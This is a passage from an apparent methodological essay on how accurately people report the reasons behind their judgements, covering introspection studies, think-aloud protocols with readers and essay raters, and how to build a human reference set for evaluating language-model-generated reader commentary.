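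This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it is little help to anyone who collects reasons to learn what produced a rating. If essays marked late in the afternoon get lower scores, a school needs to know that, even if the markers accurately remember what they thought about each essay.

Another experiment is perhaps more worrying for anyone who collects comments on texts. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating.

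Students in both groups denied that their overall liking for him had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. In the same way, a reader who dislikes a story's narrator may complain about clumsy sentences that would not have bothered them in a story they enjoyed. The complaint looks well founded because the sentences are there in the text.

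People can give equally plausible reasons for answers influenced by hidden associations. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never mentioned them unprompted. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

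These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They admitted, however, that most of the influences they expected to affect participants had no effect, while several they had expected to be irrelevant did affect them. Their own theories about what influences people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

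### Whether an outsider could give the same reasons

To test the prediction about outsiders, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who saw no file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

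For intelligence, the participants' average reports correlated .94 with the real effects, and the observers' predictions correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were not accurate, with correlations of −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers' predictions were no better. But the observers' predictions closely matched the participants' reports for all four ratings, with correlations between .77 and .99.

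Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the one an outsider would give from a general description.

A language model that writes a reader's reasons is in much the same position as these observers. It has learned from text what people think makes a story moving or dull, and can apply those theories without having been moved or bored. So if its reasons closely resemble those of real readers, both may be drawing on the same theories. The students who predicted the effect of the crib passage without having read it in the story also matched the real readers' reports very closely.

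The correlations call for some caution because each compares average effects for only five facts, so one unusual fact can change it a great deal. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If half the participants liked the applicant more for spilling coffee, half liked her less, and each knew their own reaction, the average report and the average effect would both be close to zero.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly, and stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. The last objection has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson attributed wrong reasons to misapplied theories and correct reasons to theories that happened to fit. Comparing participants with observers partly answers it, since the claim would be undermined if participants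 consistently identified their reasons more accurately than observers did. Adair and Spinner considered even this comparison confounded. For example, if participants and observers both pick up hints about the expected answer, they will agree however well the participants know themselves.

Smith and Miller also suspected that the argument protected a theory its authors favoured. In an earlier experiment by Michael Storms and Nisbett, people with insomnia took a dummy pill they believed would make them alert. They reported falling asleep 28% faster, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying. Afterwards they insisted they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they took it.

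People's denials don't count against the theory if they cannot observe such reasoning in themselves, but they may also have denied it because it never took place. Nisbett and Wilson replied to this kind of doubt that, whatever the mechanism, something about the pill must have changed how people slept, and nobody had identified it. That is a fair point about causes, but it doesn't show that the participants misdescribed their own thoughts.

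### Reasons for choices people did not make

The dispute gradually stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote a 1987 verdict that the original proposal was untestable and that refining the experiments would probably be pointless. They saw a more basic difficulty in that nobody knew what a genuine report of someone's reasons looked like, and so could not say how an invented one would differ.

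In the original study, participants looked at two photographs of women's faces, chose the one they found more attractive, and explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs, so that participants had to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. They noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, so those reasons could not be genuine. This effect is called *choice blindness*.

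In a later study, 80 people each made 15 choices, with four seconds to look at each pair. They explained six of the choices, three of them after a swap, and noticed 27.5% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they talked much as usual. One person said the choice had been easier this time because there was "much more spark in her eyes". Another praised the woman's big eyes and shapely mouth.

Johansson and colleagues compared 163 such explanations with 228 explanations of real choices. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, laughter, different kinds of words, and how much of each explanation was about the choice. Only two differences were statistically significant, both in a condition where the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute. Explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive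 adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the original study. The researchers made about fifty comparisons, so two or three significant differences would be expected by chance alone.

The photograph study does not show that people invent their reasons for real choices. Someone holding a photograph can easily describe what is attractive about it, so they may invent reasons after a swap even if they didn't when explaining a choice they had really made. Few people would defend a novel they hated if they were told it was their favourite. But a rater who has scored several hundred short answers and then has to justify one of the scores is in a position much more like that of the study's participants. If a clerical error has changed the score, the rater may explain the wrong score just as readily as the right one.

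The way someone talks also tells a listener little about whether their explanation is accurate. In the photograph experiment, hesitation, detail and warmth were about as common in explanations that could not be true as in those that could. A model that adds "hmm" and a few concrete details to its commentary may sound more like a human reader, but those features are poor evidence of accuracy even in people.

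### When giving reasons changes the judgement

All these people gave their reasons after they had judged. Giving reasons beforehand can affect the judgement itself. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked by quality. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The students' ratings correlated .55 with the experts' rankings in the group that wrote about their subject, and .11 in the group that wrote about the jams.

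In a larger experiment, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students about their preferences for college courses. Some gave reasons for their preferences, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. The researchers suggested that looking for reasons can lead people to focus on, and judge by, things that are easy to put into words but matter little. They also suggested that rating many attributes tends to make all the options look average, so the differences between them seem smaller.

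The second explanation suggests a problem with asking readers to score a long list of criteria before they give an overall verdict. Scoring the list may produce more explicit judgements, but it may also reduce the differences between the verdicts those judgements were meant to explain.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises several doubts about the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have had to rely on poor memories of the taste. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons immediately after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is far too few to settle anything. The students' written reasons also matched the ratings they then gave. They may have tried to keep the two consistent, but their reasons may also have described their new judgement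 quite accurately. In that case the reports would be both veridical and reactive, because they would accurately describe a judgement that the students would not have made without writing them.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that an attitude formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed than the original, but argued that the change can have bad consequences. Even a change for the better is a problem for someone collecting ratings, because most readers do not write down reasons before deciding whether they like a story.

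FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, which lists attempts to repeat published findings, has no entry for the jam experiment, so the evidence for its finding still comes mostly from the original 49 students. People have also confused the experiment with a different claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. An experiment with almost 400 participants failed to support that claim, as about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. This result has little bearing on the jam experiment, because people can think a choice over without putting their reasons into words.

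Anders Ericsson would not have counted any of this against thinking aloud. In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, Ericsson (2002) discussed similar experiments, in which describing a face made people worse at recognising it. Participants had to describe every feature in detail for five minutes, and he blamed the disturbance on having to produce a prescribed kind of description rather than on speaking their thoughts. The jam tasters also had to produce a prescribed kind of answer, because they were asked for reasons. His distinction fits the pattern in the experiments on thinking aloud, and it implies that people should be asked to explain a rating only after they have given it.

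### A hundred choices between homes

Most of the experiments behind Nisbett and Wilson's argument compared group averages, so they could not show whether a particular person knew their own reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and three colleagues designed a test that could show this. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States after exclusions.

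In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. The films were real, and everyone had to watch a trailer for one they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before making each choice. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

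The researchers then worked out from the choices how each person had made them. Their fullest model gives every option a value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each *x* is the option's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that attribute, from −1 to 1. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else 0. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.1, is worth 0.695 to them. A smaller home with a fine kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, is worth 0.555. The person will probably choose the large home, and the probability rises with the difference in value:

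P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here β measures how consistently the person follows the values. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best account for the 100 choices the person made.

Many people simplify, which may mean basing a choice on a single attribute, counting every attribute they care about equally, or noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts and their combinations, together with the full calculation, give six possible methods. Only about 40% of participants used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

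Finally, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones.

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | The same, without people who used one attribute | People who reported the whole method correctly (17% by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
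| Homes, same pairs for everyone | .80 | .75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | .86 | .82 | 36% |
| Films | .57 | .52 | 47% |

People who decide on one attribute can easily report their reasons, because they only have to name that attribute. They made up around half of the participants in the studies of homes, but the correlations stayed high when they were excluded.

In the remaining two studies, each observer saw all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then reported how that person had chosen, with a bonus for accuracy. The deciders received no bonus but were still more accurate. For homes, their average correlation was .80, against about .63 for observers. For films, it was .57 against about .32. These observers were a much harder standard for the deciders to beat than Nisbett and Bellows's observers, who had only a summary of the relevant facts.

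Morris and colleagues have good evidence against the claim that people know no more about their reasons than an informed outsider. They do not call it proof of direct introspection, because a decider might have known beforehand that they hate small homes, which an observer could not know. But if such background knowledge explained the result, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and they were not. Observers also did no better when they resembled the decider in age, race or similar respects.

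The result surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was .44, and only three guessed as high as .80. The specialists probably generalised too far from the older experiments.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. How people made their choices, how well the model fitted those choices and how well people understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of this variation. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and how insightful people said they were about themselves, reliably predicted accuracy. Asking readers how good they are at introspection is therefore not a reliable way to recruit those who report their reasons accurately.

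These studies do not overturn the stocking result, because they excluded anyone who chose the left or right option more than 80% of the time and asked only about the attributes in the table. A person can know exactly how much they value a good kitchen without knowing that they favour the option on the right.

### Why explaining a reaction to a text is harder

The table of attributes helped participants a great deal, because it listed everything likely to have mattered and they had only to say how much each attribute did. Hanna has to find the possible influences herself. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report accurately when the real influences are plausible and easy to call to mind, and when there are few plausible influences that made no difference. A table with nine rows suits those conditions quite well, whereas almost any sentence in a story is a plausible reason for liking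 it.

Participants in the studies also reported their general priorities across 100 decisions, rather than their reason for any one of them. Someone may know that they care most about size without knowing why they chose a particular home. Similarly, Hanna could learn from rating a hundred story openings that she usually cares more about humour than atmosphere, but "The coffee made this one a 5" is a claim about something she experienced only once.

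In the fitted models, each attribute also contributes to the total independently of the others, but in a text the effect of one detail depends on the rest. Piet's coffee, for example, is funny only because a man has just vanished.

The lower figure for films may reflect this difficulty, since plot and dialogue are closer to what readers talk about than square footage is. But it may also be lower because real films with good plots often have good dialogue too, which makes it harder to work out from someone's choices which of the two they cared about. Even in the film case, the participants read scores for plot and dialogue rather than watching a film and judging these for themselves.

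Marking essays against fixed criteria falls somewhere between choosing a home and reacting to a story. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they gave to different kinds of information. They suspected that these experts were reciting rules from their training, and proposed checking this by asking for the weights before the person sees any cases. If a marker's account after fifty essays is no more accurate than one given beforehand, it may reflect the marking guide more than how the marker judged the essays.

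### What each kind of report can support

Whether a reader's comment is good evidence depends mainly on what it claims. The examples below are things Hanna said or might have said.

| Kind of report | Example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction during reading | "Ha. Coffee. Yeah, I like that." | Good evidence that she had the reaction, but no evidence that she had no others |
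| General priorities among listed qualities | "Humour matters more to me than atmosphere." | Often accurate after many similar judgements, though some people are far off |
| The reason for one rating | "The coffee, I suppose." | A plausible reason, which someone else might have given for her |
| The effect of a change to the text | "It would be weaker without the gulls." | A guess, until other readers rate a version without the gulls |
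| The absence of an influence | "The story I read before this one made no difference." | Very little, especially for order, position or overall mood |

The weaker kinds of report are still useful. A writer may want to know which reasons readers would accept for a low rating, and a teacher may need feedback that a student can understand and act on. Commentary that draws on shared theories can serve both purposes, whether a person or a model writes it. But a developer who trains a model on thousands of answers like "The coffee, I suppose" would be mistaken to treat its output as a record of how people judge, because the model may have learned very accurately how people explain their ratings, including the wrong explanations.

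## Recording what real readers and raters think

Hanna's comments on the ferry passage total twenty words, and another reader might have said two hundred. Neither protocol alone could be the standard for judging synthetic commentary. Researchers need a *reference set*, meaning protocols from many people on the same texts, collected in a way that others could repeat.

The contents of the set depend heavily on how the researcher runs the sessions. Van den Broek, whose group has recorded readers from primary school to university, discusses ten decisions that shape the results and stresses that the best choice depends on the research question. He studied how people understand a text, so a study of how they judge one can borrow most of his procedure but needs to change a few parts.

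### Setting up the session

In his group's studies, readers say what they are thinking after every sentence. This produces a lot of data, and the comments come soon after the thoughts they describe. Asking once per paragraph interrupts readers less, but they have to reconstruct what they thought at the start of the paragraph.

Researchers can also let readers decide when to speak, which van den Broek thinks may be best for studying how people monitor their own understanding. This has some appeal for studying evaluation too, because a reader who must comment on "There were eleven" may come up with an opinion just to have something to say. But it makes silence ambiguous, since a reader who says nothing about the old man may have had no thoughts about him or may not have bothered to voice them.

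The experimenter can give readers a neutral instruction, such as to say everything that comes to mind, or ask for something specific, such as the main character's emotions. A neutral instruction is the obvious choice here, since asking for judgements can itself produce them, but a demonstration can remove that neutrality. If the experimenter shows how to think aloud by saying "nice opening", readers learn that openings are something to comment on. Van den Broek recommends that any demonstration include every kind of response, and some of his group's studies omitted the demonstration.

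Another solution is to practise on something other than texts. Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001), in *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*, studied people who mark essays for a widely used test of English as a foreign language. They trained their first group of raters on mathematics problems and counting the windows in houses, so the practice would not suggest what to look for in an essay.

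When a reader goes quiet, the experimenter can accept the silence, give neutral encouragement ("what are you thinking now?") or ask for an explanation. Asking for an explanation may clear up an obscure remark, but it also steers the answer. Van den Broek's group chose neutral encouragement, partly because children forget to speak or worry about getting it wrong. With adults, it is probably worth letting some silences stand, because a synthetic reader should also match how often real readers have nothing to say.

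Answering questions about one text also affects how people read the next, because they keep those questions in mind. Hanna may have read the ferry passage without thinking much about its score, but she will read a second passage expecting to rate it. Researchers who collect ratings cannot avoid this, but they can give each person the texts in a different order, record which came first, and check whether comments become more judgemental after the first rating.

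Readers can speak their comments or type them. Typing saves most of the work of transcription and makes large samples affordable, but it demands more writing skill and gives people time to tidy their comments. A typed reference set would probably look more like a language model's output than a spoken one would, so a model tested against it would seem more human just because the comments were typed.

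Van den Broek advises transcribing speech in full, without editing it. His group kept hesitations and false starts in its transcripts but left them out of the analysis. As a useful safeguard, Cumming and colleagues had the raters in their first group check and correct the transcripts of their own recordings.

### Ten kinds of remark

Researchers compare protocols by sorting the remarks in them into categories. Van den Broek prefers to choose the categories in advance, based on a theory, because think-aloud responses are usually too varied and noisy for categories invented afterwards to be replicable. The table gives the ten main categories his group uses. Four of the examples come from Hanna's protocol, and the rest are remarks she or another reader might have made about the same passage.

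| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text repetition | Repeating all or much of the sentence word for word | Hanna: "Eleven." |
| Paraphrase | Restating the sentence in one's own words | "So he's stuck there, counting birds." |
| Connecting inference | Explaining the sentence by linking it to the one just before | "He's getting coffee so he doesn't have to think about the old man." |
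| Reinstatement | Bringing back something from earlier than the previous sentence | "And his ferry still hasn't come." |
| Association | Background knowledge that does not help the text hang together | "My grandfather used to fish off a wall like that." |
| Elaborative or explanatory inference | Background knowledge that helps explain the sentence | "The gull probably flew off when the man moved." |
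| Predictive inference | Anticipating what comes next | "They're going to find a body." |
| Affective response | An emotional reaction to the text | Hanna: "Ha." |
| Metacognitive comment | Monitoring one's own understanding | Hanna: "Wait, was there an old man?" |
| Evaluation | Judging the quality or clarity of the text | Hanna: "Yeah, I like that." |

Coders could disagree even about a protocol this short. "Okay, ferry" repeats one word of a long sentence, so it hardly meets the definition of a repetition, though no other category fits better. When Hanna asks whether there was an old man, she is checking her understanding but also searching the earlier sentences, so the remark is partly a reinstatement. "I like that" could be an emotional reaction or a judgement of quality. That ambiguity matters little in a study of comprehension, but in a study of evaluation, the coder's choice could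 determine whether Hanna is counted as having judged the passage at all.

Under another of the group's rules, the main analyses counted only the first thing a person said at each stop. This would remove Hanna's judgement entirely, because at the last sentence she says "Ha", then "Coffee", and only then that she likes it. The researchers chose the rule because they considered first responses more spontaneous and later ones more reflective. It also gave every participant the same number of responses. They found the same patterns in the few analyses they repeated with all responses. But if readers often react before they judge, the rule will systematically miss evaluations, so a reference set for evaluation should code every response.

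The category of associations also needs care, because an association may explain a verdict better than an evaluation does. If Hanna had mentioned her grandfather, this scheme would have classed the memory as contributing nothing to coherence. That is accurate, but the memory raised her rating by a point, so coders should not treat associations as distractions.

The ten categories also do not record what a judgement is about or whether it is favourable, so "I like that" and "this drags" both count as evaluations. Coders therefore need two further labels for every evaluation and affective response, one for its target (a word, an event, a character, the whole text) and one for whether it is favourable, unfavourable or mixed.

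### Why people are reading

The schoolchildren in van den Broek's studies rarely evaluated a text or reacted to it emotionally, but how often adults evaluate a text depends partly on why they are reading it. In experiments, his group and other researchers told some undergraduates to read for study and others to read for entertainment. Some experiments also gave the study group a desk and study books, and the entertainment group a couch and magazines.

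The students who read informational texts for study repeated and paraphrased more, and drew more on background knowledge to explain the text and predict what came next. Those who read them for entertainment produced more evaluations and free associations. The pattern was weaker with stories.

A reference set therefore has to specify a reason for reading, and the synthetic reader must be given the same one. A model told to react like someone relaxing with a magazine will look wrong when compared with protocols from students preparing for a test, even if it imitates relaxed readers perfectly. The setting may matter too, because a volunteer in a laboratory with a microphone may not be reading for pleasure, even when instructed to.

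People reading for the same purpose also read differently. Among struggling readers at school, van den Broek and others found one group that stayed close to the sentence and another that drew widely on background knowledge, often inaccurately. The two groups did equally badly on tests of recall and comprehension, so only their protocols showed the difference. It is an open question whether adults fall into similar groups, but if they do, an average protocol wouldn't describe any real reader, and researchers should keep each person's comments separate.

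### People whose task is to judge

Essay raters evaluate far more than ordinary readers do, because they have to produce a score. Cumming and colleagues recorded ten experienced teachers of English as a second language, who each scored 60 test essays from 1 to 6. They also recorded seven experienced American raters of native speakers' essays, who scored 40 each. The researchers gave the raters no criteria, because they wanted to see which ones the raters would use.

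The researchers then coded 137 protocols about 20 essays for 35 kinds of behaviour. They started a new unit wherever a rater paused for five seconds or more, read from the essay, or began or finished an assessment. About 41% of the coded behaviour was interpretation, such as reading the essay or working out what a phrase meant, and 59% was judgement. The two groups divided their attention differently:

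| Focus | Teachers of English as a second language | Raters of native speakers' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Their own procedure, such as reading, setting criteria and deciding scores | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Ideas and rhetoric | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Language | 36.4% | 28.3% |

The language teachers paid more attention to grammar, types of error and length. The American raters noticed the argument more and described essays in livelier words such as "skimpy" or "tepid". They also tended to picture the writer at work on the essay, whereas the teachers pictured a language learner or a university student.

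The differences between the two groups may reflect their professional backgrounds, but also the conditions under which they produced their protocols. The teachers practised together, earned an hourly rate and belonged to the research team. The Americans received written instructions by courier, worked alone and earned a fixed fee. The Americans' protocols were about half as long, and most of the Americans read an essay quickly before summing up their impressions. Cumming and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may explain some of the differences. They ran no significance tests, and they chose the 20 essays because raters had scored them consistently, so little can be inferred from the figures about essays on which raters disagree.

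The quality of an essay also affects what raters talk about. The American raters gave 29.8% of their attention to ideas and rhetoric when they scored an essay low and 37.0% when they scored it high, while the share on language fell from 32.3% to 26.0%. The teachers' published figures are harder to use, because their averages for high and low essays fit their overall average only if they almost ignored ideas in the middling essays, which seems unlikely. But *The impact of rater experience and essay quality on raters' decision-making behaviors* (Sahan, 2019) found a similar shift among 28 raters in Turkey, who emphasised style, grammar and mechanics in weak essays, and rhetoric and general impressions in strong ones. Synthetic monologues that contain the same proportions of complaints about grammar and praise for ideas for every text would not reproduce this shift.

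Raters rarely talk the way Hanna did. Judgements of interest, originality or creativity made up 0.9% of the behaviour that Cumming and colleagues coded, and consideration of personal response or biases made up 0.8%. Raters' protocols are therefore a poor standard for a model that imitates someone reading for pleasure, as Hanna's would be for an automatic essay marker.

Raters who agree with each other comment differently from those who don't. Wolfe (2005), in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, studied 36 people scoring school stories with a fixed *rubric*, a guide that describes what each score means. He divided them into three groups of 12 by how closely their scores matched other raters', and asked them all to think aloud about the same 24 stories.

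| | Highest agreement | Middle | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores announced before finishing a story (average per rater) | 0.42 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
| Share of evaluative comments made in the middle of reading | 6% | 31% | 24% |
| Share of comments that used the rubric's vocabulary | 47% | 34% | 34% |

The raters with the highest agreement mostly read each story to the end before judging it, and then used the rubric's own words about half the time. They considered about as many aspects of each story as the other raters did, and made about as many personal remarks.

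Selecting raters for high agreement gives a reference set cleaner scores, but it favours people who say little about quality while they read. A model trained to imitate them would write a verdict in rubric language, which language models already do easily. If the aim is to capture judgement as it develops, the less consistent raters may be more informative.

Raters may also judge a text first and then put that judgement into the rubric's words. A rater who says "cohesion, so a 3" may have started from an impression, not from the rubric. In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) recorded four trained and reliable raters of a test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They formed a complex, intuitive impression on first reading, and then had to reconcile it with the features of the text and the wording of the scale. The scale did not cover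 every case, so they developed their own scoring strategies. Lumley had chosen scripts with surprising scores, which probably made this difficulty more visible than usual.

Each of the four produced about 10,350 to 17,500 words on 24 short texts, or very roughly 430 to 730 words per text. Even protocols this long are incomplete; Cumming and colleagues describe their own extensive transcripts as only a fragment of what raters attended to.

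Differences between individual raters are hard to train away or explain. Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, compared a single overall score with separate scores for several qualities, and found that the raters were the main source of variation in scores and decision-making. Sahan suggests that more experienced raters may rely more on their own judgement and less on the criteria. This is compatible with Wolfe's finding, because he grouped raters by agreement, and long experience does not guarantee agreement. *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, a thesis on spoken English, found no obvious relationship between what raters commented on and how they scored. Two raters can therefore give the same score but different reasons, so a reference set needs several raters for each text to show how often this happens.

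### Whether thinking aloud changes essay scores

In 2011 Khaled Barkaoui published a direct test with 60 essay raters, about half of them novices. Twenty-five of the raters scored 12 essays silently and 12 other essays while thinking aloud. They did this first with one type of scale and, two weeks later, with another. The other raters scored everything silently.

Raters' severity when rating silently correlated .83 with their severity when thinking aloud, which is fairly reassuring for the group as a whole. But in 10 of the 50 combinations of rater and scale, the rater's severity differed significantly between the two conditions. Chance alone would produce two or three. Thinking aloud therefore seems to have changed the scores of a minority of raters, which an average would largely have hidden.

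The raters always worked silently first and read different essays in the two conditions, so practice, tiredness or the essays themselves may explain part of the change.

Barkaoui also interviewed the 25 raters about their protocols. Nine said they could not voice all their thoughts, and six of those nine were experienced. Sixteen found the procedure very difficult or tiring, and 14 thought it slowed them down. Seven said it lowered their confidence in their ratings. They had instructions to talk as if to themselves, but awareness of an audience seems to have affected seven of the 25.

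Of the 25 raters, 19 believed that thinking aloud had not affected their scores. People are poor at detecting the absence of an influence, so this belief is weaker evidence than the scores themselves. The reports of missing thoughts are more credible, since people can notice when a thought goes by too fast to say. But these reports don't measure how much is missing, and probably more than nine protocols had gaps.

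### Is there a monologue to record?

Readers will comment after every sentence if asked to, but their comments do not show that they were thinking in words before they were asked.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt's method, *descriptive experience sampling*, comes closer to answering this. Participants note what was in their experience just before each random beep, and later go through their notes with an interviewer who tries not to suggest answers. They repeat this over several days, because most people are bad at it at first. Besides inner speech, they describe images, feelings, sensations and what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolised thinking*, which is having a definite thought without words or pictures.

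Inner speech appears in about a quarter of samples on average, but the rate varies enormously between people. When Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt sampled 30 students, some never reported inner speech, and the highest rate was three quarters of a person's samples. Hurlburt's group estimated that inner speech occurs about 3% of the time during silent reading, but that figure covers only the words on the page. A reader can pronounce the text inwardly without forming opinions about it in words, or form such opinions without pronouncing the text.

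The type of passage also matters. Alan Moore and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found that readers reported more inner speech when reading dialogue and more visual imagery when reading vivid description. Hanna, who reads about a wall and some gulls, may be picturing the harbour more than talking to herself about it.

Schwitzgebel is also the best-known critic of Hurlburt's method. In a 2007 book, the two questioned one woman about her samples and argued over how far to believe her. Schwitzgebel doubts that people reliably describe even their present experience. Careful interviewing may also teach participants to see their experience in the interviewer's terms, and there is no independent record to check their answers against. Participants who speak words inwardly but forget them before writing the note would also lower the estimate. The 3% figure therefore does not establish how people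 read, though both men distrust the general claims untrained people make about their inner lives.

Some of Hanna's reactions may never have been in words until she spoke. That possibility is enough reason to describe the reference set as what readers said when asked, rather than as a record of inner monologue.

Researchers can estimate how often readers judge a text at all by having a small group read normally, stopping only when a beeper sounds at a few random points to say what was in mind just before. They cannot estimate this from comments collected after every sentence, because asking for comments may prompt some of the judgements.

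### A minimum reference set

The requirements below are for a set that can test synthetic commentary on short texts. Research has not established how many readers or texts are enough, so the numbers are practical minimums.

| Element | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Readers | People like those the model is supposed to imitate, with their experience and training on record. Keep ordinary readers and trained raters in separate sets. |
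| Texts | Twenty texts of the relevant type, from weak to strong, in a different order for each person. Mark each person's first text. |
| Readers per text | Twenty who think aloud, so that two groups of ten can be compared to estimate the human ceiling. |
| Silent comparison | Twenty more per text, assigned at random, who read at the same pace and only give ratings. Compare the average and spread across all texts, because groups this small will miss modest effects on any one text. |
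| Random stops | A small separate group who read normally and report only at a few random points. |
| Reason for reading | One stated purpose, the same for everybody and for the model. |
| Instruction and practice | One neutral instruction, kept word for word, with practice on a task that involves no judging of texts. |
| Timing and silence | Comments after each sentence, with "nothing" as an acceptable answer. Record every silence and every prompt from the experimenter. |
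| Verdict and reasons | A rating after each text, then a question about the reason. Store the answer separately from the comments made during reading. |
| Transcript | Spoken comments with hesitations included, linked to the sentence that prompted them and checked by the speaker. |
| Coding | Every remark, with the ten categories plus the target and direction of each reaction. Two people code at least a third of the protocols independently and report their agreement on evaluations separately. |
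| Release | Each person's protocol and rating, so that users can see the disagreements as well as the averages. |

Wolfe used two coders for a third of the material, and their agreement was high on every dimension he reported. Agreement on evaluations needs its own figure because evaluations may be rare, and coders who agree about hundreds of paraphrases can look reliable overall while disagreeing about most of the evaluations.

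A project that cannot do all of this should reduce the number of texts before the number of readers per text. With 20 readers for each of ten texts, a researcher can still tell whether a model's comments fall within the range of human ones. If 200 texts have one reader each, the researcher cannot tell whether the model or the reader is unusual when their comments differ.

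## Generating synthetic reader commentary

A researcher with a good reference set has twenty people's responses to the ferry passage. To add a synthetic one, they must decide what to give the language model besides the passage. The usual methods leave it with different things to make up:

| Method | What the model receives besides the passage | What it must invent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | A request to think aloud | The reader and all of the thoughts |
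| Reader profile | Facts about a person, such as age, habits and tastes | How those facts affect this person's response to this passage |
| Human examples | A few real protocols, usually about other texts | Thoughts about this passage |
| Fine-tuning on human protocols | Nothing more at the time of writing, but many protocols during earlier training | Thoughts about this passage |
| Writing backward | The rating a real person gave | Everything that led to the rating |

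Developers often combine these. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples.

### Instructions, profiles and examples

A plain instruction produced the polished paragraph about gulls and pacing. More background doesn't necessarily help, since it made Borchers and colleagues' simulated chemistry students sound even smoother and wordier.

Models that work only from instructions are also poor at guessing what a particular person thought. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with AI systems about tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, the participants privately typed 10,174 thoughts, which were their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. Three leading models of the time tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap in meaning and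 3 means partial overlap, the guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The models did worse on reactions, which are closer to a reader's commentary, even though they could usually see what the person wrote next.

The guesses may have been plausible despite these scores, since several reactions can fit the same conversation, and another person might not have guessed much better. But the models lacked information that people had kept to themselves. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private thoughts but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

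A profile supplies some of what is missing. The best evidence on its effect comes from studies of online shopping. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 51 people using Amazon over four weeks. A browser extension logged their actions and occasionally, at random, asked about the latest one, for example, "You clicked on the 'buy now' button. Why did you do that?" The dataset contains 28,904 actions and 604 answers. The shoppers also completed a survey about their circumstances, shopping habits and personality.

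These answers have strengths as verbal reports because people were shopping for themselves and were questioned soon after they acted. But they were asked for a reason, so a shopper who had clicked without much thought still had to come up with one.

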